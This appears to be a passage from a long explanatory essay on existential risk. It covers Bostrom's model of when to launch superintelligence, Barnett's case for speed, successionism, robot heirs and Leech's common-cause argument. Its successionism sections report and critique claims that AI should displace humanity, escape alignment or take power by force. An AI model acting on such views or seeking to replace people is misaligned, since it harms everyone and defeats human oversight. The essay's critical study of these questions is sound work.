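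Discounting future years lowers the break-even risk considerably. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's formulas make 40 expected years worth about 18 years lived now, and 1,400 worth about 33, so the break-even risk is 44 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it is 32 per cent.

Caution about one's own life has a weaker effect, at least as Bostrom models it. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, which suggests that a second forty years matters less to them than the first. Bostrom draws on research in health economics and treats the value of a lifespan as proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. A life 35 times as long is then worth about 14 times as much, and without discounting, the break-even risk falls from 97 to 93 per cent.

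But nobody has ever chosen between 40 years and 1,400, so the power of 0.74 is a long extrapolation. Somebody who thinks 1,400 years would be only twice as good as 40 should accept a risk of at most 50 per cent. Bostrom also considers the view that a life is like a cup, full at about seventy. He suspects that people find this plausible because old age now brings pain, loneliness and failing powers, which the new medicine would remove. That may explain much of the view's appeal, but some people would still say that a healthy person of three hundred has lived long enough.

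### How long to wait

A patient may be better off waiting for a more skilful surgeon. Bostrom next assumes that safety research cuts the risk of a disastrous launch by a fixed fraction each year, while people keep dying at the usual rate.

Let *p* be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* the rate at which research lowers it. Waiting a year gains each person about *r* × *p* × *L*₁ years of expected life through greater safety, plus the year itself. It also exposes them to a chance of 1/*L*₀, or one in 40, of dying before the launch and missing what it offers, which is worth (1 − *p*) × *L*₁. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

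*p* = (1/*L*₀ − 1/*L*₁) ÷ (1/*L*₀ + *r*)

If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold *p* is 18.6 per cent. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent, the best wait is eight months. Discounting at 3 per cent adds 0.03 to the second bracket, which lowers the threshold to 15 per cent and lengthens the best wait to 2.6 years.

The table gives this threshold for different speeds of safety research, with Bostrom's waiting times for a risk that starts at 50 per cent.

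| Yearly cut in risk | Launch below this risk | Wait from 50% | Launch below, with 3% discounting | Wait from 50%, with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | 44% | Never launch |
| 1% | 69% | None | 37% | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 15% | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.2% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Two people with identical values could therefore accept very different risks. If one expects researchers to halve the danger every year, she should wait until it falls to about 3 per cent before launching. If the other expects them to reduce it by only 1 per cent a year, he should launch at 69 per cent, because he would probably die before it fell much further.

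Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest just after somebody has built a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers will then have the real thing to test. In one scenario, such a system is five years away, the risk starts at 20 per cent, and safety work removes 5 per cent of it a year until then. Once the system exists, the rate jumps to 70 per cent a year for a few months and then slows. The best pause before launch is about nine months. Bostrom sums up his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": if people could also choose when the system arrives, they would do best to have it at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

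He also models safety tests that a dangerous system usually fails. People should then launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't, instead of fixing a date in advance. This helps only if those in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

Bostrom warns that a real pause might come too early, drive the work into secret or military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. Enforcing it might also require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. Some supporters of technology reject long-range plans because of the same worry.

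He says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. It leaves out the interests of future generations and considerations he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds, aliens, and the possibility that we live in a simulation. In the LessWrong discussion, he added that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view.

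### Barnett's case for going faster

Matthew Barnett, who cofounded an AI startup and considers himself an effective altruist, goes further and argues for faster AI development. He wants cures for ageing and other benefits to reach the people he knows and loves, and he thinks these benefits are comparable in importance to the existential risks. He gives substantial but not overwhelming weight to people alive today, and he knows that a committed longtermist would not.

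Barnett's case also depends on what he expects to happen. He thinks AI systems with their own goals would be more likely to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people than to overthrow governments. He took the apparently ethical behaviour of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as evidence that developers can align AI with human values fairly easily. He also believes that societies usually regulate new technologies too much, and that campaigners for stricter rules would therefore probably make things worse. One critic named synthetic biology as a technology that governments regulate too little. Barnett's concern for the interests of AI systems themselves is a separate reason for his position.

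Barnett would probably not cure ageing if doing so raised the chance of human extinction by 40 percentage points. In Bostrom's two-choice model without discounting, that gamble would be clearly worth taking. Barnett can refuse it and still favour speed because he thinks the real risk is much lower. If he shared Yudkowsky's forecast, his concern for living people would give him a strong reason to stop. A longtermist who shared all of Barnett's forecasts might have little objection to moving quickly. The benefits to living people matter most between these extremes, when the added risk is perhaps a few per cent and a longtermist would still refuse it.

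### Gambling with other people's lives

A heart patient decides for herself whether to have a risky operation, and only she dies if it fails, whereas a decision to build superintelligence could risk everyone's life. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's analysis leaves no place for the patient's preferences and gives the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that one can work out which choice would serve people's interests without saying who should make it. He also expects the actual decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

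The reply is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but people who would be wise to consent may still not have done so. A supporter of speed could answer that delay also harms people without their consent, such as a woman with two years to live who would die during a ten-year pause. Still, most people think killing someone is worse than failing to rescue them, and a company that launches a system with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone is doing more than failing to rescue people.

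Another reader responded to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, killing 97 per cent of people for certain, so that the remaining 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, is as good as a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. The first option is better if future generations matter at all, since the survivors could have children. Yet almost everyone would find it horrifying. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the numbers match, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. Both points are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that his model doesn't include. If those count, the break-even risk alone can't settle the question.

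### Children and parents

Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so he thinks giving priority to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch.

His formula shows how large the conflict can be between old and young people who think only of their own lives. If safety research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, someone with ten years left should want a launch once the risk falls below 48 per cent, but someone with seventy years left should want to wait until it is about 11 per cent.

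Most grandparents care about their grandchildren, though, and would wait longer for their sake. Bostrom notes that the young also love their parents and grandparents, which would lead them to accept an earlier date, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel. That may be right for the average date, but it doesn't help the child who would have preferred to wait, and children are least able to have a say.

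### What living people want for humanity

In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka made a broader objection, comparing the person-affecting stance to someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't mind killing others to do so. He added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have bet everything on tiny chances of immortality. This overstates the case a little, because the simple rule favours the gamble only if the chance of success is at least 3 per cent when the prize is 1,400 years. But under that rule, a medieval king should have used a potion that had a 5 per cent chance of working and would otherwise kill everyone. If he had, we would probably not exist.

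A person-affecting utilitarian can reply that nobody would have been wronged by our absence. Habryka's better point is that people now alive care whether humanity continues. He believes almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily until their deaths. Governments also regulate nuclear waste to protect people centuries from now.

One reader answered that people's behaviour suggests a weaker concern for posterity. People are having fewer children, political debate is mostly about the living, and emissions have kept rising despite decades of talk about the climate. Bostrom himself noted that governments often run up debts for later generations to pay. Still, people can care less about posterity than about their own families without being indifferent to it. Concern for posterity can also count within a broad person-affecting view, since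 a living person whose deepest hope is that humanity will go on loses something if it ends.

Even modest concern for future generations delays the launch by years. Another reader reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the launch moved from 8 months away to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from about 1,120 more years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent. When people would give up half, the delay was at least 28 years in every case that included a launch.

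Other people don't want to live for centuries. For them *L*₁ is no better than *L*₀, and the break-even risk is zero unless the technology improves their lives in some other way.

### Whether the cure would come

The gamble also depends on medicine that nobody has yet developed. Bostrom expects superintelligence to speed up biology enormously, but he admits, when discussing the weaker systems that would come first, that new treatments usually need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. The same delays could follow the launch of superintelligence if people kept their present rules for testing drugs.

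The simple rule can include this doubt. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that a successful launch leads to the 1,400-year lifespan, and that otherwise people live their usual 40 years. Life expectancy after success is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, and the break-even risk is 1 − 40/176, or 77 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, the break-even risk is 25 per cent. Doubt about the cure therefore does not defeat the argument on its own, but it weakens the argument much more when combined with a 3 per cent discount rate. The break-even risk then falls to about 7 per cent with a 10 per cent chance of a cure, and below 1 per cent with a 1 per cent chance.

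The break-even risk also depends on how many people get the treatment. One reader asked what would follow if only 3,000 billionaires received it. Their extra centuries would raise average life expectancy across eight billion people by about four and a half hours, so the break-even risk would be roughly one in 78,000.

Several readers also wanted Bostrom to compare superintelligence with other ways of escaping death, such as ordinary research on ageing or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them). He agreed that progress on either would be a reason to wait longer. He said cryonics may already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up for it, and longevity research has so far been slow. His own models partly support the readers. If people stopped ageing before the launch of superintelligence, they would lose little by waiting for it to be made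 safer, and Bostrom thinks a delay of fifty years might then make sense. He did not estimate how likely such a breakthrough in ageing is, but someone who thinks it quite likely has a good reason to favour waiting.

### Why the acceptable risk varies so much

Waiting is dangerous for a person, who has about a one-in-40 chance of dying each year. Humanity is far less likely to die out in a given year. The waiting formula can be applied to humanity by replacing a person's yearly risk of death with humanity's yearly risk of extinction from other causes, assuming that a successful launch would remove most of those other dangers. If that extinction risk is 0.1 per cent a century and safety research removes 10 per cent of the launch risk each year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about one in 10,000. An average person thinking only of their own lifespan would launch at a risk of nearly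 one in five, which is about 2,000 times greater.

The gap is smaller when the world is already very dangerous. If other causes give humanity a 20 per cent chance of extinction each century, and research reduces the launch risk by only 5 per cent a year, the threshold is about 4 per cent for humanity and 32 per cent for the average person. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few per cent, and worried that it would be rational for selfish actors to take even greater risks.

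The same contrast appears in how much delay a safer launch justifies. Lowering the launch risk by one percentage point adds about 14 years of expected life for someone who stands to gain 1,400, while a year's delay takes away about 34. For that person, the reduction is therefore worth a delay of about five months. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that for a utilitarian who counts all future lives, it would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

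## Replacing humanity with artificial successors

When Bostrom asks how much risk living people should accept from superintelligence, he gives no value to the outcome in which it kills everyone, because none of them would survive to benefit. Some advocates of technology would value this outcome differently if the machines went on to build their own civilisation, because they want a great future but don't require humans in it. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial minds to replace humanity, and some of its supporters work on building such minds.

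### From Moravec's robots to worthy successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its best-known early form in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that human genes had "finally outsmarted themselves" because people would build machines able to take over from them (quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*). He thought people should welcome this, since the machines would be "the children of our minds". Parents expect to die before their children and often hope the children will surpass them, so the comparison makes replacement by robots look like an ordinary change of generations. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), the philosopher Alexandre Erler names the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as another early author who thought replacement could be desirable under certain conditions.

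At Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, the Google cofounder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). The term implies that favoring one's own species is like racism. Musk replied that he was pro-human.

Musk's more recent remarks are harder to interpret. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (reported in Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took Musk to mean that machines should replace us. Musk didn't say in the post what happens to humans afterwards, so it is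 also compatible with their living on.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward), has publicly defended succession more fully than anyone else in this history. Truthdig quotes a talk in which he said that machines may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. In the abstract of a later talk, *The future of AI* (2026), he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and says people should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure.

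Effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, put less emphasis on pride in our offspring. One of their websites expresses faith in a process of adaptation that leads to a "technocapital singularity", and adds, "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure."

In May 2026, the journalist Sigal Samuel reported for Vox on meetings Dan Faggella holds about what he calls a "worthy successor". "Worthy" implies a standard that a machine could fail even if it were clever enough to defeat us. Samuel describes AI successionists as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir. They believe AIs could become our moral superiors, so they think it wrong to suppress them or even to align them with human values.

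In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres, who quotes this description, objects that the label draws attention away from a larger group, the many people in Silicon Valley who reject replacement by AI but want posthumans to replace the human species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. That is a fair point about terminal extinction, the disappearance of the species with or without successors. But people who hope to become posthuman expect to survive the change, unlike people killed by machines, so there is good reason to keep a separate word for replacement by AI.

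### Inevitable, acceptable, better or second best

People who speak favourably of succession make at least four claims, and often switch between them without saying so. They may mean that replacement is inevitable, that it is permissible, that it would be better than human survival, or that it is a second-best outcome if humans are doomed anyway.

Sutton argues for inevitability. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he gave these reasons:

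1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that either AI or humans augmented by AI will succeed present-day humanity. His first reason, the lack of consensus, makes a lasting halt to AI development difficult but doesn't make succession certain. Governments can agree on a particular restriction without sharing a worldview, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did in 1963 when they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. His fourth reason, that the most intelligent will gain power, is doubtful among humans, since the cleverest people seldom rule. It is more plausible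 when the gap in intelligence is as large as that between humans and chimpanzees. But chimpanzees still exist, though they have lost most of their power over their surroundings. Even if Sutton is right about who will have power, it would take a further argument to show that humans will disappear.

Whether an outcome is inevitable also has little bearing on whether it is good. Everyone will die, but doctors still try to delay death and make it less painful. Patel accepted all four of Sutton's reasons but wanted to know what kind of succession to expect. He said that someone living under the tsar in the 1900s might have wanted change but would still have been wise to ask what kind before supporting it.

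Sutton replied that people's attitudes to change depend on how good they think the present is, and he thinks it is "pretty bad". He warned against feeling entitled, as if humans should always have things their way because they were here first, and he advised people to work on their families and local goals. He also said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is in tension with his argument that succession is inevitable, because if it will happen whatever anyone decides, it won't be voluntary for people who refuse it.

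Page's accusation supports the claim that letting machines replace humanity is permissible. If preferring humans is a prejudice, it isn't a good reason to keep machines from taking over, but that doesn't show that machines would do better. Sutton sometimes makes the same modest claim. Turing Post quotes him as saying that the arrival of AI successors "need not be viewed as bad in any way". At other times he goes further. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he told an audience at the National University of Singapore that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good" for the world. That is closer to the views of Moravec, who welcomes such successors, and of the successionists Samuel describes, who believe that a world run by machines would be better. The accelerationists' website expresses indifference to humans, which is enough to make replacing them permissible but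 not preferable.

The most cautious of the four claims is that replacement is a second best. Lavazza and Vilaça argue in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024) that humans should try to avoid extinction and should build robot heirs in case they fail. An employee of a large AI company interviewed by Teslo in *Handing over humanity* (2026) takes a related view about control, expecting a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He would prefer a different outcome, but he sees no way to stop this one and thinks it much better than everyone dying. In his scenario humans would lose power but would not be replaced.

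*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people close to AI development feel tension between the danger of their work and their wish to be on the right side of history, so they look for a story that relieves it. Successionism is one such story, though a less common one than "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" (artificial intelligence at roughly human level). This may be true of some researchers, but it doesn't refute their view, because people can have self-serving reasons for believing something correct. Opponents of successionism may also have a motive, since people dislike hearing that the world would be better off without them.

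### The argument from value

Successionists who think replacement would be good usually reason along these lines:

1. What matters is mind, or the good things in a mind's life, such as happiness, love and understanding. The species of the mind makes no difference.
2. Artificial minds could have as much of these things as humans, or far more.
3. So a world of artificial minds could be better than a world of humans.
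4. So it would be acceptable, or good, for artificial minds to take humanity's place.

Many transhumanists accept the first three steps. By Bostrom's estimates, the Virgo Supercluster could support 10¹⁵ times as many simulated minds as biological humans. If their lives were equally good, then on the total view almost all the value of a great future could come from simulated lives.

But a person can want computers full of happy minds without wanting them to replace anyone, since the supercluster has room for both. Even if it didn't, a better result would not always justify displacing someone. A happier family that would get more out of your house than you do has no right to evict you. A successionist needs to explain why humanity's claim to its future is weaker than your claim to your house, or else hold that only total value matters and that you should give up the house too.

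### Whether anyone would be at home

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, describes two futures without humans. In the happier one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy. They have factions, monuments, and art that would be beautiful even though we might not understand it. In the other, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It isn't conscious, and it studies physics when that helps it make more paperclips but does no philosophy. Alexander expects something between the two by default, and would call the result "catastrophic" or "basically fine" depending on the details.

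Alexander worries most about whether the successors would be conscious, that is, able to have experiences at all. Consciousness may be a basic feature of information processing, in which case anything clever enough to outcompete us would probably have it. Or it may come with only a few kinds of processing, and a machine could do everything useful without it. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing like them. Alexander also asks whether successors would be distinct individuals or more like a hive, and whether they would make music, which may be a by-product of how human brains are built. A company or state that ruthlessly optimised its machines for one purpose might remove such traits because it considered them wasteful.

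It is hard to see how anyone would check whether a machine has experiences. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed a test that looks for signs of experience in a machine's answers. A tester might ask whether it thinks of itself as something other than its physical self, or see how it handles ideas such as reincarnation and body swapping. Lavazza and Vilaça think that advanced language models could pass easily if nobody restricted what they learned. Such a model has been trained on a great deal of human writing about souls and body swaps, so a fluent answer may reflect that training more than any experience.

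Someone who ranks futures by expected value could favour replacing humanity with machines even if they doubted that the machines would be conscious. Suppose a machine civilisation would be ten times as good as a human one if its members were conscious, and worth nothing if they weren't. A 10 per cent chance of consciousness would give the two futures equal expected value, and a 20 per cent chance would give the machine future twice the expected value of the human one.

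But the same method gives this person a strong reason to wait. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the machines are conscious, handing over now is worth 0.1 × 10, or 1, the same as keeping humans. If people could first find out whether the machines were conscious, and hand over only if they were, the expected value would be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.9. Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed therefore also applies to a committed successionist who cares mainly about how good the galaxy will be in the end, provided that the delay itself adds little danger.

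Concern about AI's goals leads to a similar conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect training to give AI goals that nobody chose. If they are right, the first machine able to replace humanity would probably be a bad successor by a successionist's own standards, and someone who wants a worthy successor could join them in opposing it. Alexander's position is similar. He is unsure whether the future should be human, but thinks the kind of AI he could accept won't appear by default, and that making one would take the same work as making an AI that people could trust with decisions about humanity's fate.

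### The point of view of the universe

Claiming that a machine civilisation would be better requires a standard that doesn't simply favour humans or machines. Sutton suggests taking the point of view of the universe. He divides its history into four stages, in which dust gives way to stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and living things give rise to designed entities. Plants and animals are replicators that copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents can make an intelligent child, but they can't explain its intelligence or redesign it. Sutton expects machines to design other machines, and therefore to change faster and in more ways.

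This may be a good description of what is coming, but the order of the stages does not show that each is an improvement. Nobody was harmed when dust collapsed into stars, but the next transition could kill billions of people. The universe has no preferences by which to judge the stages. It is also unclear whether today's AI belongs in an age of design. Patel said that people worry about handing so much power so quickly to "entities we don't fully understand", and a trained AI system is more like a child than a bridge in how little we understand it.

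Elsewhere in the interview, when Patel suggested giving AI good values, as one would a child, Sutton questioned whether there are universal values that everybody can agree on. If there are none, it is harder for him to argue that succession is good from any point of view other than his own. Lavazza and Vilaça concede in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), their reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, that no objective "view from nowhere" supplies a universal model of what is right. They still think that humanity has made undeniable moral progress and that its values could continue in other forms.

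Some critics of successionism prefer humanity to its artificial successors much as they prefer their own families, without trying to prove that humans are worth more. They admit that a neutral definition of value would give humans no extra weight for being biological. But they would not sterilise their relatives to make room for cleverer and kinder people, and they see no reason to accept the same bargain for the species.

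A successionist can answer that people have many inborn preferences they would do better to resist, such as hostility to outsiders, and that racists have also appealed to love of their own kind. The comparison has some force, but it is a better argument against cruelty than against self-preservation. A mother may feed her own child before her neighbour's, but not by stealing the neighbour's food. Loyalty to humanity could similarly justify refusing to step aside without justifying the mistreatment of conscious machines. Alexander thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people.

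Samuel responds to the successionists by calling for a new humanism. It could rest on loyalty, or on the rights of the people who already live on Earth. A humanism based on humans being the cleverest creatures would fail as soon as a machine was cleverer.

Someone can be a successionist without wanting to maximize a single quantity in the universe. A reader of *Alignment and succession*, a post on LessWrong, agreed that anyone whose mathematics makes a uniform gas cloud the best possible world should distrust the mathematics. But the reader could also imagine people someday favouring replacement because they admire an AI system's compassion, intelligence and poetry. People can love a particular mind more easily than an equation, and criticizing the formulas doesn't answer this argument. A critic would also have to explain why admiring someone is no reason to want a world with nobody else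 in it.

### Descendants and invaders

Sutton says we can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship alone isn't much comfort, since the Nazis were human too, and nobody would be happy to learn that the next generation would be Nazis.

How successors arrive may matter more than whether we call them family. Suppose people change a little in each generation for 10,000 years, each generation raises and approves of the next, and by the end nobody is human. Now suppose instead that machines kill everyone in a week and then build exactly the same civilisation. On the total view, these histories differ very little in value, because eight billion lives are a tiny share of all those still to come. Most people would find the difference enormous. Many critics of successionism would accept the slow version,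 in which people value their children for their own sake and not merely as steps towards something better.

Alexander imagines a fleet of aliens on its way to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. If a clever trick with microbes could stop them, he bets that even Page would use it. Alexander thinks that the rights to life, liberty and property override questions about whose civilisation is better, and that aliens willing to kill us for our resources aren't as superior as they think. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it did not want to replace us by force.

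Another possibility, between slow change and violence, is that people have fewer and fewer children and machines carry on after the last people die. Alexander includes this among the possible endings of his happier story. On a person-affecting view, this need not wrong anyone if the last generation lives well and freely chooses not to have children. Someone who wants the species to continue would still regard it as a great loss.

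Some people hope to avoid the choice by merging with AI. OpenAI head Sam Altman wrote in "The Merge" (2017) that humans could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge successfully. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes a 2016 interview in which he called a merge "our best scenario" because otherwise either we would enslave the AI or it would enslave us. Truthdig argues that the human species would still be extinct if everyone became a digital mind. That is true, but people who came through the change as themselves would have no reason to consider it their death.

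Alexander doubts that a merger will happen by default. People have never merged with their swords, guns or cars, even though a surgeon could implant a sword in someone's arm. Merging with AI would mean rewiring every part of the brain until it was unclear whose brain it was. He also expects a combination of human and AI to become useless before long. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If he is right, people who merge will do so because they want to, and merging will do little to prevent the conflict that Altman fears, since AIs that have not merged will still be more powerful.

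### Robot heirs as an insurance policy

Lavazza and Vilaça start from the belief that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, so their disappearance would be a loss to the universe. They imagine a slow threat, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses, that people realize they cannot escape. People could then build humanoid robots to carry on the best of humanity. Some robots would each learn from one person's memories, habits, tastes and affections, as the robot Klara does with a sick girl in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Others could draw on human experience in general.

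The robots would probably not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think they would preserve part of what extinction would wipe out. They could behave well towards each other and keep human knowledge, and they might one day restart life from chemical ingredients or speed up the evolution of creatures like us. Because factories could not copy everyone, somebody would have to decide which people to replicate and which traits to leave out. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that nations would agree on this, so they would give the choice to a machine-learning algorithm trained as neutrally as possible. This seems optimistic, because engineers would have to tell the algorithm what counts as a good successor, and the same disagreement would arise over that.

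Erler thinks the proposal accepts extinction too quickly, because the money and talent spent on creating successors could go towards preventing the disaster. He also points out that a rogue superintelligence might interfere with the robots, and that a friendly AI strong enough to protect them could presumably protect humanity too.

Erler's deeper objection is that a planet of unconscious robots would be of doubtful value, even if they kept advancing science and culture. He expects that few people would choose extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker, entirely unaware of what they were doing, even if they played the piano superbly or finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. If the successors were conscious, however, their world could have a good deal of value. And if individual people survived as those successors, Erler would call it a "benign" extinction,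 in which the species disappears but its members do not.

In their reply, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça deny that they want to hasten extinction or are quick to accept it. They compare the robots to an insurance policy and think people can work on preventing extinction and developing successors at the same time. They also suggest hybrids that use brain organoids (small models of the brain grown from human cells) and might be more likely to be conscious than silicon alone.

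The case for building robot successors as insurance against extinction depends on what they would cost and how much value they would preserve. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent and robots would preserve a tenth of the value of humanity's future, a plan certain to work is worth 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent of that value, the same as cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Erler's objection is strongest if the robots are expensive and unconscious and cheap ways of reducing the risk remain. Lavazza and Vilaça have a stronger case once people have tried those and failed. Their proposal also requires either a slow disaster or robots that already exist, because a sudden nuclear war would leave no time to build them.

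### What a successionist can sign

A successionist who cares about conscious minds can sincerely sign a statement against final extinction, which leaves no successors, but may refuse to sign one against terminal extinction. This position is consistent with Bostrom's definition of existential risk. The table shows how three people might judge five outcomes. All three value conscious minds but disagree about when it is acceptable for such minds to succeed us.

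| Outcome | Thinks conscious successors would be better | Accepts successors only without force | Wants the human species to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plague kills everyone and leaves no successors | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Unconscious machines kill everyone | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Conscious machines kill everyone and flourish | Good on balance | Bad | Bad |
| Humans choose to have no more children, and conscious machines flourish | Good | Acceptable | Bad |
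| Everyone chooses to become posthuman | Good | Acceptable | Bad |

All three could endorse the statement "we should prevent human extinction" if its meaning were left vague, but they would disagree about AI. Suppose a great future with humans is worth 100, and a safety rule moves 10 percentage points of probability from machine takeover to human survival. If someone thinks a world of conscious machines would be worth 80, the rule gains 2. If she thinks it would be worth 100, the rule gains nothing, and at 150 it loses 5. Now suppose a vaccine programme cuts by 10 points the risk that a plague will kill everyone before any successors exist. That would be worth 10 to her even if the future contained only humans, and more if it might contain better successors.

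For now, the first kind of outcome covers most of the dangers people worry about. Lavazza and Vilaça think an AI won't be able to supply its own energy for a long time, unless it can build capable robots to do the work. Until then, a virus that killed everyone would also shut down the power stations and the machines that depend on them, so a successionist has as much reason as anyone to keep humans alive. This reason would disappear once machines could maintain themselves. A successionist with no special concern for humans might then see the same virus as a tragedy for eight billion people, but not as a threat to the future.

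## The argument that survival serves almost every value

People who reject both the transhumanist's hopes and the successionist's may still want humanity to survive for the sake of something else. Gavin Leech (2018), in *Existential risk as common cause*, imagines a person who thinks art is the only thing that makes life worth living. She could spend her days in galleries, or earn a lot of money and give it to artists. Leech suggests that she should also pay attention to how the world might end, since nobody can enjoy art if everyone is dead. He sets out the common-cause argument in three steps:

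1. Aesthetic experience is good in itself.
2. The extinction of life would destroy all aesthetic experience and prevent any more.
3. So it is good to reduce existential risk, because doing so protects what aesthetic experience depends on.

The same argument works for values other than art. A believer who thinks worship is good in itself has a reason to prevent extinction, because it would end all worship on Earth. The believer and the art lover may disagree about whether a cathedral is mainly for God or for beauty, but both lose something if nobody is left to enter it. Leech borrows a list of about 150 candidate values from Caspar Oesterheld. The list runs from abundance to wisdom and includes friendship, monogamy and punctuality, as well as crime, racism and suffering.

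Worship fits the argument less easily than art does, because a believer may expect it to continue in heaven after human extinction. A Christian reader of Leech's post thought that believers have somewhat less reason to worry than atheists, because God also acts in history. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, considers the idea that God won't let extinction happen and rejects it as an excuse for doing nothing.

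Leech's second step is about extinction, but his conclusion is about existential risk, which for Bostrom includes permanent stagnation. A humanity that never advanced could still have plenty of art and worship, so the argument gives the art lover a reason to prevent extinction but not stagnation. If artificial minds could enjoy art, the argument gives her a reason to prevent only final extinction.

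### From a reason to a priority

As Leech admits, it is obvious that the end of the world would be bad from many points of view. His more interesting claim is that preventing it should come before supporting art or worship directly. He is 70 per cent confident in the argument. The stronger claim holds only if extinction is fairly likely fairly soon, people can do something about it, and they give reasonable weight to future lives.

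Suppose the world spends $100 billion a year on art, and a donor has $1 billion to give. If she gives it to artists, she buys about a hundredth of a year's art. Suppose the same sum spent on safety would cut this year's chance of extinction by 1 per cent, from 1 in 10,000 to 0.99 in 10,000. Gregory Lewis (2018) uses these safety figures in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* and considers them cautious by the standards of people in the field. They give the donor a one-in-a-million chance of saving all future art. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, she saves a hundredth of a year's art in expectation, the same amount the artists would have produced. If it would last a million years, she saves a hundred times as much.

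At a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity can expect to last about 10,000 years, so the two gifts are equally good. They would be equally good at any other constant risk too, because the level of risk cancels out, as in the simple model of *High risk, low reward*. The art lover would have to believe that the risk will fall later, that art will become much more plentiful, or that safety is cheaper than Lewis assumed to put safety first.

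Discounting complicates this argument. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, an endless future of art is worth only about a hundred years of today's art, and the gift to safety does a hundredth as much good as the gift to artists. *Extinction risk and longtermism* explains that economists often discount only because humanity might not survive. The Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, assumed a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction over a century, or about 0.1 per cent a year. Someone who discounts for this reason doesn't care less about later people, and shouldn't count the same risk twice. But Beard and Kaczmarek argue in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that moral concern for wellbeing should itself decline with time, partly because of special duties and considerations of equality. An art lover who agrees with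 them may do more good by funding a gallery than by funding safety.

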